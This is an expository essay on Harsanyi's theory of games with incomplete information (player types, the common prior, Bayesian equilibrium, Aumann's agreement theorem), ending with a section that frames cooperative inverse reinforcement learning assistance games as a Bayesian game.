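# Harsanyi's "Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players" and the roots of assistance games

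## The problem of unknown payoffs and Harsanyi's player types

In a game with incomplete information, some players do not know the rules, and above all what the other players stand to gain or lose. Most real dealings are like this. A buyer does not know the lowest price a seller would take, and a government does not know the costs of the firm it regulates. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), John C. Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out what became the standard method for analysing such games. He gave each player a private "type", let chance draw the types before play begins, and assumed that everybody knows the odds of the draw. Assistance games, in which an AI assistant works for a human whose wishes it does not know, have the same form.

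### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is about choices whose results also depend on what other people, called players, choose. A strategy is a player's complete plan, covering every point at which that player may have to act. A payoff is a number for how much a player values a result, and a player who is unsure of the result tries to maximize the expected payoff (the average weighted by probability). A player's payoff function assigns a payoff to every combination of the players' strategies.

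Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each can either hold its price or cut it. Each cell below lists firm 1's profit first and firm 2's second.

| | Firm 2 holds | Firm 2 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 holds** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **Firm 1 cuts** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Firm 2 earns more by cutting its price, whatever firm 1 does. Firm 1 does best by matching firm 2's choice. So both cut, and neither could then gain by changing its price alone. A set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium, after John Nash, who proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one if players may choose at random. Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, says the Nash equilibrium is still the main tool for working out what happens when interests conflict. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. Here, both firms would earn twice as much if neither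 cut its price.

If firm 2 instead has high costs and the other payoffs stay the same, cutting its price earns it only 2 if firm 1 holds and 0 if firm 1 cuts. Firm 2 will then hold whatever firm 1 does, so firm 1 does best to hold too, and each earns 6. If firm 1 does not know its rival's costs, it does not know which of these two games it is in. If it assigns probability *p* to low costs, its expected payoff is 6 − 5*p* from holding and 4 − *p* from cutting, so it should hold if *p* is below one half.

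That is incomplete information, which is easy to confuse with imperfect information. Harsanyi explains the distinction in a footnote, because his whole method depends on it. With imperfect information, the players know the rules but have not seen every earlier move, including the moves made by chance. In poker, the usual example, players can't see each other's hands, but they all know the deck and which hands beat which. By the 1960s game theorists had written a great deal about imperfect information but could do very little with incomplete information.

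### The regress of expectations

Firm 1 needed only one guess in this example because firm 2's best price did not depend on firm 1's. Usually it does, and then firm 1 needs an endless series of guesses. Harsanyi considers two firms that compete on price, neither of which knows the other's exact costs and financial resources. Firm 1's choice depends on what it believes about firm 2's payoff function, which Harsanyi calls a first-order expectation. But firm 2's choice depends on what it believes about firm 1's payoffs, so firm 1 also needs a belief about that belief, called a second-order expectation. It then needs a belief about what firm 2 thinks firm 1 thinks about firm 2's payoffs, and so on. Later writers call this series a belief hierarchy.

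Firm 1's first-order expectation is a probability distribution over the payoff functions that firm 2 might have. Its second-order expectation is a distribution over the first-order distributions that firm 2 might hold, and each further level is a distribution over those of the level below. With *n* players, each has *n* − 1 first-order expectations and (*n* − 1)² second-order ones, so each firm in an industry of ten needs 9 of the first and 81 of the second before it reaches the third level. The mathematician Robert Aumann had shown how to define these distributions rigorously, but Harsanyi thought any model built directly on them would still be "extremely complicated and cumbersome". He thought the regress was the main reason the theory had made so little progress.

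Harsanyi (1962) had already addressed the regress in *Bargaining in ignorance of the opponent's utility function*, the first version of which dates from December 1957. According to *The homeless observer* (Fontaine, 2010), his attention moved over these years from what a social scientist can learn about people to what people know about one another. He read the original version of his new theory at a conference in Princeton in April 1965 and revised it after discussing it with Aumann, Michael Maschler and Reinhard Selten at a workshop in Jerusalem that autumn. *Management Science* published it in three parts, in November 1967, January 1968 and March 1968.

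### Reducing ignorance to ignorance of payoffs

Part I begins by shrinking the problem. Harsanyi lists three things that a player may not know:

- **Outcomes:** which physical result each combination of strategies produces.
- **Utilities:** how much a player, possibly even the player in question, values each result.
- **Available strategies:** what a player is able to do at all.

Ignorance of the physical outcomes and ignorance of a player's utilities both amount to ignorance of that player's payoff function, because the function maps each combination of strategies to a physical result and then to the value of that result for the player.

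Uncertainty about which strategies a player has can be treated as uncertainty about payoffs. It makes no difference to the game whether a player cannot use a strategy or never uses it because the payoff would always be too low. The analyst therefore gives each player the longest list of strategies that anyone thinks he might have, assumes that everybody knows the list, and represents any doubt about whether he has a strategy as doubt about its payoff. Harsanyi's example is an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has, a situation that can be described in two ways. If an enemy strategy is defined as "fire half of your guns", the army is unsure of the outcome. If it is defined as "fire 500 guns", the army is unsure whether the enemy has that strategy.

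Uncertainty about what another player knows is also uncertainty about which strategies are available to that player. A rival who knows whether an event happened can do one thing if it did and another if it did not. A rival who doesn't know cannot make his actions depend on the event, so he lacks that conditional strategy.

### Types

This leaves a game in which everybody knows all the strategies but, in general, not the payoff functions. Harsanyi sorts the unknown quantities in these functions by who knows them. Some, such as next year's demand, are unknown to everyone. Each player averages over these using his own probabilities, which removes them from the payoff functions. Others, such as a firm's own costs, are private. The players' beliefs are also at least partly private.

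For each player *i*, Harsanyi then puts the payoff quantities that *i* knows privately and the private details of *i*'s beliefs into one list, cᵢ. He calls it an information vector or an attribute vector, depending on whether one thinks of it as what the player knows or as what the player is like. Each possible value of cᵢ is a possible type of player *i*. Players know their own types but generally not each other's.

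Payoffs may depend on everybody's type. If firm 1 has paid for a survey of demand, the findings are part of firm 1's type, but they bear on firm 2's profits as well. So Harsanyi writes player *i*'s payoff as

Vᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ; c₁, …, cₙ),

where the s's are the strategies. He writes beliefs as Rᵢ(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ), the probability that player *i*, being of type cᵢ, gives to each combination c₋ᵢ of the other players' types.

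This last expression removes the regress. Because the other players' types include their beliefs, a single distribution over types captures a player's beliefs about payoffs, beliefs about others' beliefs about payoffs, and every higher level of belief. The modeler doesn't have to write out these levels but can derive any of them.

### The opening lottery

The original game, with its incomplete information, is now the list

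G = {S₁, …, Sₙ; C₁, …, Cₙ; V₁, …, Vₙ; R₁, …, Rₙ}.

Here Sᵢ is the set of player *i*'s strategies, Cᵢ the set of *i*'s possible types, Vᵢ the payoff function and Rᵢ the beliefs. Next to it Harsanyi sets a second game:

G∗ = {S₁, …, Sₙ; C₁, …, Cₙ; V₁, …, Vₙ; R∗}.

The two lists differ only at the end, where G has *n* separate beliefs, one for each player, and G∗ has a single probability distribution R∗ over all combinations of types. Harsanyi calls R∗ the "basic probability distribution"; today it is usually called the common prior. Every player knows R∗. In G∗, chance moves first by drawing a combination of types from R∗, and each player then learns only his own type.

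Every player in G∗ knows the rules, including the odds of the draw and the payoffs for each combination of types. The players lack only the result of a chance move that they did not see. This is imperfect information, as in poker, and game theorists already knew how to handle it. Harsanyi calls a game of this form a Bayesian game.

He calls G and G∗ Bayes-equivalent if their strategies, types and payoffs are the same and if

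Rᵢ(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) = R∗(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ)

for every player. In words: the belief that a type simply has in G must equal, number for number, the belief that the same type would reach in G∗ by starting from R∗ and taking its own type into account. Whether a suitable R∗ exists depends on the beliefs, a matter Harsanyi leaves to Part III.

Gul has an example that shows the machinery at work. Two gamblers can bet on "high" (4, 5 or 6) or "low" (1, 2 or 3). Somebody rolls a die in another room, tells the first gambler whether the number is odd or even, and tells the second whether it is prime. Each gambler thus has two possible types, and R∗ is this table:

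| | Second hears "prime" | Second hears "not prime" |
|---|---|---|
| **First hears "even"** | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| **First hears "odd"** | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Suppose the die shows 2. The first gambler hears "even", which leaves 2, 4 and 6, so she gives "high" a probability of 2/3. She thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the second gambler heard "prime" and gives "high" a probability of 1/3, and a 2/3 chance that he heard "not prime" and gives it 2/3. She derives her beliefs about his beliefs from the same table as her beliefs about the die. If she learns that he is betting on "low", she can infer that the number is prime. The only even prime is 2, so she switches her bet to "low".

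Statisticians knew stories like this before Harsanyi, and the economist William Vickrey had used one to study auctions. According to Gul, Harsanyi added the argument that every case of unequal information has this structure, even when there is no die or other room.

The weak point in that argument is an assumption, which Harsanyi openly calls a postulate, that players treat their own opinions about probabilities exactly as they would treat known odds. This is what "Bayesian" means in his title. Players will act alike in both games only if the assumption holds, because the probabilities in G are somebody's opinions, while those in G∗ are the known odds of a lottery. It fails for a person who dislikes betting on unknown odds. The equivalence also holds, strictly, only from the standpoint of one player at a time, since the whole description of G, including the beliefs it gives to everyone else,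 is that player's picture of the situation.

### Three readings of the lottery

Real firms don't draw their costs from a lottery, so Harsanyi gives three interpretations of the opening draw. Payoffs, information and probabilities are essentially the same in all three, but each interpretation is awkward in its own way.

The random-vector reading is G∗ taken literally. The players exist, the game starts, and chance then assigns each of them a type. This assumes that a player exists for some time, however short, without knowing his own type, like a firm without costs or a person without preferences. The assumption matters because it affects when the players can plan. If they exist before the draw, they could choose a type-contingent strategy then, with a plan for each type they might turn out to have. Harsanyi calls this a "normalized strategy", and a firm with two possible prices and three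 possible types has eight of them. But real players choose only once they know their own type, and Harsanyi warns that an analyst who forgets this can get strange results.

In the prior-lottery reading, chance picks the players themselves. Each player is drawn from a separate population of possible players, who vary in their costs and beliefs. The types drawn may be correlated across players. Harsanyi thinks this model best describes how real situations arise. It shows the process as seen by an observer who knows everything the players know in common but nothing that any of them knows privately. However, the model is not formally a game, because a game by definition must have its players from the start, before any move by chance.

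Selten suggested the third reading to Harsanyi privately. It has one player for every type, so if each of two firms could be of three types, the game has six players. All six choose a strategy. Then a lottery picks one of firm 1's three players and one of firm 2's three to be active, and the others get nothing. The drawback is that four of the players do not correspond to anybody. The advantages are that every player knows his own type from the start and that the model works even without a common prior. Selten's version is still in use. In *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, Manea defines equilibrium through an "interim game" with the same one-player-per-type structure.

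Economists were slow to adopt Harsanyi's theory. In the 1970s several began studying markets in which one side knows more than the other, and Gul describes them labouring over points that Harsanyi had settled years before. Michael Spence, who studied how job applicants signal their ability to employers, could not decide what the probabilities in his model meant and suggested that they were stable population frequencies. In Harsanyi's framework he could have read them that way or simply as beliefs. The theory was used sooner in arms control. The biographical entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* lists it among the foundations of a project for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the late 1960s. By the 1980s Bayesian games were routine in economics, and in 1994 Harsanyi shared the Nobel prize in economics with Nash and Selten. In the *Award ceremony speech*, Mäler said that game theorists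 had thought the problem of incomplete information insurmountable.

### Types and belief hierarchies

Types look like a shortcut, and a shortcut may leave something out. Perhaps there are belief hierarchies that no type can represent.

It is easy to derive a hierarchy of beliefs from a type. In *Epistemic Game Theory*, Siniscalchi (2007) considers two players, each with two possible types and each unsure whether some fact about the other is *a* or *b*.

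| Type | Its belief about the other player |
|---|---|
| t₁ | certainly *a* and of type t₂ |
| t₁′ | certainly of type t₂′; *a* with probability 0.3, *b* with 0.7 |
| t₂ | *a* and of type t₁′, or *b* and of type t₁, with probability 0.5 each |
| t₂′ | certainly *b* and of type t₁′ |

Type t₁ is certain of *a*. She is also certain that player 2 is t₂, and therefore that he finds *a* and *b* equally likely. At the next level, she is certain that he gives probability 0.5 to her being t₁′, and so to her thinking *b* 70 per cent likely. The four lines determine the beliefs of all four types at every level.

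The other direction is harder. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir gave the best-known answer in 1985, which is that a type can represent a player's whole hierarchy of beliefs, provided that beliefs at different levels do not contradict each other. If I think rain is 30 per cent likely, then my joint belief about the rain and your forecast must also make rain 30 per cent likely. Each player must also be certain that the others' beliefs are coherent in this sense, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on. Every hierarchy that meets these conditions is a type in a single "universal type space", and every type in any smaller model corresponds to a type in that space.

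Earlier constructions existed, and later authors reached the result with weaker mathematical assumptions. Siniscalchi reports that universal type spaces also exist for some beliefs that are not single probabilities, such as sets of probabilities. When a model records only which possibilities a player can rule out, in general no structure contains all the others, but Thomas Mariotti, Martin Meier and Michele Piccione built one that does by adding assumptions about which possibilities lie close to one another (a topology). All these results are about types in general, and the few types written down in a particular model may still exclude beliefs that the real players have.

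Types can even contain more information than belief hierarchies do. In an example of Manea's, the state of the world is θ or θ′, and player 1 can play safe for a payoff of 0.6 or take a risk. Taking the risk yields 1 if player 2 goes left in state θ or right in state θ′, and otherwise 0. Player 2 always gets 0. In one version, each player has a single type and thinks the two states equally likely. The risk then has an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever player 2 does, so player 1 plays safe. In the other version, each player has two types. Every type still thinks the states equally likely and is certain that the other player does too, so the belief hierarchies are the same as before. But the two players' types together give information about the state, although neither does alone. If one type of player 2 goes left and the other goes right, the risk has an expected payoff of 2/3 for one type of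 player 1, who should now take it. Equilibrium play can therefore depend on how the analyst has drawn up the types, as well as on what the players believe about the state and about each other's beliefs at every level.

None of this requires a common prior. In Siniscalchi's table, t₂ thinks it quite possible that player 1 is t₁′, while t₁′ is certain that player 2 is not t₂. No lottery with a positive chance of drawing t₂ could produce both beliefs. The single R∗ in Harsanyi's second game is therefore a further assumption, beyond the use of types. It is still a common assumption, as Kojevnikov and Song (2025) observe in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, and some critics still find it implausible.

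## Bayesian equilibrium and the common prior

Harsanyi points out that replacing a game of incomplete information with a lottery does not determine how to play it. In Part II, *Bayesian Equilibrium Points* (1968), he addresses this by extending Nash equilibrium to games with types. In Part III, *The Basic Probability Distribution of the Game* (1968), he returns to the common prior and asks when the players' separate beliefs could all have come from a single prior.

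### A plan for every type

A player knows its own type, but its strategy must still specify what it would do as each type it could have been, because the other players don't know its type. Their best choices depend on what each of those possible types would do, and the player's own best choice depends on theirs.

In a Bayesian equilibrium, each type of each player does the best it can, given its beliefs and the others' plans. Write sᵢ\*(cᵢ) for what player *i*'s plan prescribes for type cᵢ. With finitely many types, the plans are a Bayesian equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every type cᵢ, the choice sᵢ = sᵢ\*(cᵢ) maximizes

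∑ Rᵢ(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) · Vᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ\*(c₋ᵢ); c₁, …, cₙ),

where the sum runs over all combinations c₋ᵢ of the other players' types.

Suppose a firm is considering entering a market that another firm, the incumbent, monopolizes. The incumbent may be tough or soft, and only the incumbent knows which. If the entrant enters, the incumbent can start a price war or share the market.

| | Entrant | Tough incumbent | Soft incumbent |
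|---|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Entrant enters, incumbent fights** | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Entrant enters, incumbent gives way** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

After entry, a tough incumbent does better by fighting and a soft one by giving way. If the entrant expects this and assigns probability *q* to the incumbent being tough, its expected payoff from entering is 2(1 − *q*) − *q* = 2 − 3*q*, so it should enter if *q* is below 2/3. When *q* is 1/2, the entrant expects to gain 0.5 by entering, and it is a Bayesian equilibrium for the entrant to enter and for the incumbent to fight if tough and give way if soft. When *q* is above 2/3, the entrant stays out, and a soft incumbent earns 3 instead of 1 because the entrant thinks it is probably tough.

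Harsanyi's main result in Part II is that the Nash equilibria of the Bayesian game G∗ are exactly the Bayesian equilibria of the original game G. The two definitions look different, because a player in G∗ could choose a whole plan before the draw and would then care about its payoff averaged over all its types. If the entrant comes in and the two types are equally likely, the incumbent's four possible plans have these averages:

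| Incumbent's plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Fight if tough, give way if soft | 1 |
| Always give way | 0.5 |
| Always fight | 0 |
| Give way if tough, fight if soft | −0.5 |

The plan that is best on average is also best for each type, because the average is a sum with one term per type, and what a type does affects only its own term. Harsanyi notes an exception for a type with probability zero, whose choice has no effect on the average.

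The entry game has another, less plausible equilibrium. If both types of incumbent plan to fight, the entrant stays out, and a soft incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight because it never has to. Harsanyi's definition allows this empty threat. Stricter definitions, several of them due to Selten, rule it out by requiring the incumbent's plan to be optimal even if entry occurs.

Some equilibria do not depend on the odds. Peck, in lecture notes from Ohio State University, works through an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Each bidder's type is what the object is worth to that bidder, and bidding exactly that amount is an equilibrium. A bidder who values the object at 100 and bids 70 will miss a profit of 20 if the best rival bid is 80. Bidding 130 would win the object from a rival who bids 120, at a loss of 20. Truthful bidding is best whatever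 the others do, so it is an equilibrium whatever the bidders believe about one another. The equilibrium of the entry game does depend on *q*, so it matters a great deal where *q* comes from.

It also matters if *q* is wrong. In Part II, Harsanyi uses his theory to analyse how a player can exploit an opponent's mistaken beliefs. Suppose that only three in ten incumbents of this kind are tough, but the entrant thinks eight in ten are. The entrant will stay out, so a soft incumbent that knows of the mistake can skip the price cut it was planning to make to discourage entry. The theory already covers this case, because beliefs are part of a player's type. The incumbent works out what the entrant's false belief will lead it to do and chooses the best reply.

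### Committing too early

The normal form of the game is a table of type-contingent strategies, with payoffs averaged over all types. Harsanyi thinks it is useful for finding equilibria but in many cases "highly unsatisfactory" as a picture of the situation, because it represents the players as committing to their plans before they learn their types.

The difference matters once players can make binding agreements, and Harsanyi's own numerical example is a bargaining game. A simpler example shows the problem. Two people have to divide 100 dollars. Each has a 50% chance, independent of the other's, of owing half of what he receives to a creditor; otherwise he keeps it all. Each knows only his own position. They consider a contract under which, if only one of them is in debt, the other takes the whole sum, and otherwise they split it evenly.

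| Expected amount kept | Even split | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Before learning one's type** | 37.50 | 43.75 |
| **Knowing one has no debts** | 50 | 75 |
| **Knowing one is in debt** | 25 | 12.50 |

Both people would sign the contract if they could bargain before the draw, because less of the money goes to creditors. But a person who is in debt already knows it when the bargaining starts, and he will refuse. An analyst who worked from the normal form would therefore predict a contract that half of all real bargainers would turn down.

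Harsanyi describes Bayesian games as games with "delayed commitment". He proposes replacing the normal form with a "semi-normal form", which keeps the type-contingent strategies but gives each type its own expected payoff, calculated from what that type knows.

### When separate beliefs fit one prior

The beliefs in the original game G need not fit any common prior. Let player 1 be of type A or B and player 2 of type X or Y, and start from a case in which a common prior does exist:

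| | Player 2 is X | Player 2 is Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is A** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Player 1 is B** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Type A thinks X is four times as likely as Y, since 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. Type B's odds on X are 0.2 / 0.3, or 2/3. So player 1's odds on X are 6 times as high if he is A as if he is B. Player 2's odds on A are 2 if she is X and 1/3 if she is Y, which is also a ratio of 6. The ratios match because both equal (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.2).

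An analyst who knows only these four beliefs can recover the prior. The analyst can start by giving the combination of A and X a weight of 4. Type A's odds then make the weight of A and Y equal to 1, type X's odds make that of B and X equal to 2, and type B's odds make that of B and Y equal to 3. The weights add up to 10, and dividing them by 10 gives the original table. The analyst has not yet used type Y's odds and can check the weights against them. The weights require those odds to be 1 to 3, which matches type Y's belief.

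The same steps show why the prior is "essentially unique", as Harsanyi proves in Part III, because each belief determines the next weight. He says "essentially" because some games fall into separate parts, where some types of player 1 can only meet certain types of player 2. The players' beliefs then don't determine how likely each part is, but this makes no difference because every player knows which part he is in.

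If player 1's beliefs do not depend on his type, his ratio is 1. Suppose A and B both give X a probability of 0.6, while player 2's beliefs stay as they were, with a ratio of 6. No common prior can produce these beliefs, because player 1's require the two types to be statistically independent and player 2's require them to be correlated.

If one player has k₁ types, the other has k₂, and every type considers all of the other player's types possible, the beliefs must pass (k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1) such checks. With ten types each, that is 81 equations, and beliefs formed separately would be very unlikely to satisfy them all. If one player has only one type, there are no checks, so the entry game always has a common prior. That prior can still be inaccurate, because consistency only requires the players' beliefs to agree with each other. For example, an entrant who believes that eight in ten incumbents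 are tough, when only three in ten are, has beliefs that fit a common prior of 0.8.

Players without a common prior will accept bets that players with one would not. In the inconsistent example, let player 1 pay player 2 one dollar if the types are A and X or B and Y. Let player 2 pay player 1 one dollar if the types are B and X, and two dollars if they are A and Y. Player 1 expects to gain 20 cents whichever type he is. Player 2 expects to gain 33 cents if she is X and 25 cents if she is Y. Both expect to gain even though the bet only moves money between them, so a bookmaker could charge each of them 10 cents to arrange it and make 20 cents without risk. With finitely many types, the players lack a common prior exactly when there is a bet between them that every type of both players expects to profit from.

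In Part III, Harsanyi advises using a consistent model unless there is a special reason not to. He calls some inconsistencies spurious. For example, two firms may disagree about how common low costs are because each has seen the accounts of different companies. If the modeler enlarges the types to include this information, the firms' beliefs may fit a common prior.

For inconsistencies that remain, Harsanyi uses Selten's model, which has one player for every type. Each of these players has its own beliefs and maximizes its own expected payoff, so their beliefs need not agree. If there are finitely many types and strategies, this is an ordinary finite game, and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. With infinitely many types, an equilibrium may not exist. Kojevnikov and Song cite a game with finitely many actions that has none when the types make up the whole universal type space. They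 prove that equilibria exist in a wide class of games if all the beliefs are "absolutely continuous" with respect to one reference distribution in which the payoff state and the players' types are independent. This means that any event with probability zero under the reference distribution also has probability zero under every type's beliefs. This condition is much weaker than a common prior, and finite type spaces always satisfy it.

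### Where differences in belief come from

Equilibrium does not require a common prior, so assuming one needs a separate justification. Harsanyi's justification appeals to rationality. As Aumann summarizes it in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), people who have always received precisely the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities, so any difference in people's beliefs must come from a difference in what they have learned. Aumann called this the Harsanyi doctrine.

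Aumann proved that two people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree", however different their information. That is, if their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

To prove this, let P be the smallest event that is common knowledge, and suppose it is common knowledge that the two people assign probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ to the event in question. P divides into the different things the first person might have learned, and her probability is *q*₁ in each case, so under her prior the event's probability given P is also *q*₁. By the same reasoning, it is *q*₂ under the second person's prior. They have the same prior, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

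Two people with the same prior can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, and the event occurs in states 1 and 4. The first person learns whether the state is in the pair 1–2 or the pair 3–4, and the second learns only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, the first person gives the event a probability of 1/2, the second gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. They can still disagree because the second person cannot rule out state 3. In state 3, the first person could not rule out state 4, and in state 4 the second person would be certain of the event.

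People can resolve such differences by telling each other their probabilities. In Aumann's example, two people start out considering every bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, but they will eventually agree if they keep announcing their revised probabilities.

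People often disagree with others whose judgement they respect, and Aumann conceded that his theorem might therefore count as evidence against Harsanyi's view. He replied that people may suspect each other of errors in handling the evidence, such as the systematic biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. This reply protects the doctrine as an account of ideal reasoners. But if disagreement comes from faulty reasoning, the people who disagree are not the Bayesian players of Harsanyi's theory, and a model that gives them a common prior will get their behaviour wrong.

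Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists readily accept that people's tastes are their own but not that their probabilities are. In Leonard Savage's theory, on which the Bayesian approach rests, each person's choices reveal that person's own tastes and probabilities, and nothing in the axioms requires two people's probabilities to agree. Harsanyi needs a further principle, roughly that people with no information are in symmetrical positions and so must think alike. Peck describes the doctrine as a matter of faith and doubts that anyone could apply it strictly. To do so, a modeler would have to go back to a time when the players had no differences, perhaps even to what a player believed before having any DNA.

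According to a note by the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, Aumann gave what he thought was a better argument in an early version of a 1987 paper, but left it out of the final version because he had found a flaw.

A common prior is also hard to disprove by asking people what they believe. As long as the players' priors rule out the same states, then for any finite n, some other model with a common prior will match their beliefs at the first n levels of the hierarchy, so the assumption restricts only the hierarchy as a whole.

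### Beliefs about what the opponent will do

A more radical objection is to equilibrium rather than to the prior. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that if probabilities are personal opinions, a player can have an opinion about an opponent's next move just as it can about the weather. The player should then choose whatever maximizes its expected payoff given that opinion, and does not need an equilibrium. On this view, many of game theory's traditional distinctions, such as that between two players and several, matter less, while the distinction between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more.

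Harsanyi's *Comment* on their paper (1982) answered that this throws away important information, namely that the players are rational and expect one another to be. In the entry game, suppose an entrant thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the incumbent is tough, but a 70 per cent chance that it will fight. Based on the second figure, the entrant stays out, and Kadane and Larkey would not object. But if tough incumbents always fight, the two figures are consistent only if soft incumbents fight more than 60 per cent of the time, even though they lose by fighting. An entrant who takes the incumbent to be rational should drop the second figure and enter. Harsanyi added that even when players are not fully rational, game theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

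His answer works well here because, once the entrant has entered, each type of incumbent has one clearly better choice. It is less convincing when a player's best move depends on what the opponent expects. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, observes that player 1 will play his part of an equilibrium only if he believes player 2 will play hers, and she will play hers only if she believes he will play his. This is "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling", and the difficulty is worse when a game has several equilibria.

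Aumann's solution was to keep the common prior and treat the players' own actions as part of the uncertain state of the world, as Kadane and Larkey would. He proved that if it is common knowledge that everyone maximizes expected payoff, play must follow a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players act as if chance had privately suggested an action to each of them, and nobody could gain by doing something else. For example, suppose two players can each yield or insist. Both get 6 if both yield and 0 if both insist; otherwise the one who insists gets 7 and the other gets 2. Chance chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields. A player told to yield then expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from insisting. A player told to insist knows that the other will yield, so insisting gives 7 and yielding would give 6. On average each player gets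 5, more than the 4⅔ each expects in the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium, where they randomize independently.

Aumann concluded that equilibrium is an "unavoidable consequence" of the Bayesian view. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, denied this by questioning what the prior is. It may be only a device for writing down the players' present belief hierarchies, in which case nobody ever held it and the assumption that it is common has no clear meaning. Or the players may actually have held it at an earlier stage, an idea Gul considers distinctly un-Bayesian. He also finds it odd that players at that stage should have probabilities for their own future actions.

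Aumann's paper already contains part of a reply. Each player has to consider the situation as an outside observer would, including the types he knows he is not, because the other players do not know his type. That is a good reason to write down the full set of types, but not a reason for everyone who takes the outside view to assign them the same probabilities.

The bookmaker's sure profit suggests a way to define the common prior by what players would do now, without any earlier stage. Nau and McCardle (1990) require that the players, taken together, not offer an outsider a riskless gain, and from this they derive a weakened form of the common prior instead of assuming it. Nau (1992), in *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, extends the approach to Harsanyi's games, but without Nash's requirement that the players' choices be statistically independent. A defender of personal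 probabilities can still object to the starting point. In the bet between players 1 and 2, only the two together are sure to lose. Each expects to win, and neither has made a mistake given his or her own beliefs.

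## The assistance game as a Bayesian game

The disputes over the common prior mostly concern games in which each player knows something the other does not. In an assistance game, only the human has private information. She knows what she wants, the AI assistant does not, and both receive the same payoff. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition on which most later work builds, and the model was first called CIRL, after the paper's title.

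### The CIRL definition

With a few letters changed so that they do not clash with Harsanyi's, a CIRL game is the list

M = {X; Aᴴ, Aᴿ; T; Θ, r; P₀; γ}.

X is the set of world states. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the human and to the assistant, which the paper calls a robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of reward parameters θ, each of which stands for one thing the human might want. r(x, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for a single step if θ is the true parameter. P₀ is a joint probability distribution over the starting state and θ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

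Play begins with a draw from P₀. Both players see the starting state, but only the human sees θ, which then stays fixed. At each step both players observe the state and choose actions, each sees what the other did, and T produces the next state. Both earn r at every step, but the assistant does not see the amount, from which it could often work out θ. The human's policy maps θ and the history of states and actions to her next action, while the assistant's policy has only the history to go on. An optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected value of

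r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on.

This is Harsanyi's game G∗ with two players:

| Harsanyi's model | CIRL |
|---|---|
| Player 1's type, c₁ | The reward parameter θ |
| Player 2's type, c₂ | A single type, the same in every draw |
| Common prior, R∗ | P₀ |
| Strategies | Policies |
| Payoff functions, V₁ and V₂ | One function for both players, the expected discounted sum of r |
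| Chance draws the types, and each player learns its own | Chance draws θ, and the human sees it |

The human's policy is a type-contingent strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) defines her policies this way, as maps from a private preference to an action. The assistant uses her policy to interpret her action by considering what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

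Because the assistant has only one type, the regress of expectations stops almost at once. The assistant is unsure of θ, but the human knows its exact initial belief, since P₀ is part of the rules. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that, given the human's policy, either player can compute the assistant's current belief at any point in the game from the moves so far. The human can therefore plan as if that belief were a visible part of the world.

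The common prior is also easier to justify here. In the published NIPS reviews of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), one reviewer calls it strange that both players know the distribution of θ, and suggests treating P₀ as simply the assistant's prior belief. Harsanyi's consistency conditions allow this because the assistant has only one type, and when a player has a single type, any belief that player holds fits some common prior. The human already knows her own preferences, but she still needs to know P₀ to predict what the assistant will do. Suppose her action can show only which of two goods she prefers. An assistant that started with a broad prior over her preferences may then produce only that good, while one that started nearly certain that she likes both about equally will keep producing some of each.

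### What CIRL adds

Harsanyi's players generally want different things, so usually no pair of strategies is best for both. When the players have identical payoffs, such a pair exists. It is always an equilibrium because the shared payoff is already at its maximum, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Identical payoffs also remove any reason to mislead. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that shows how quickly communication becomes less informative as interests diverge. A sender knows a number θ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and sends a message that has no direct effect on payoffs to a receiver, who then picks a number *y*. The receiver wants *y* to equal θ, while the sender wants it to equal θ + *b*. In every equilibrium the sender reveals only which of a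 few intervals contains θ. There can be at most three intervals if *b* is 0.05 and two if it is 0.1, and if *b* is 0.25 or more the messages carry no information. In an assistance game *b* is zero, so the players' interests don't limit how much the human can convey.

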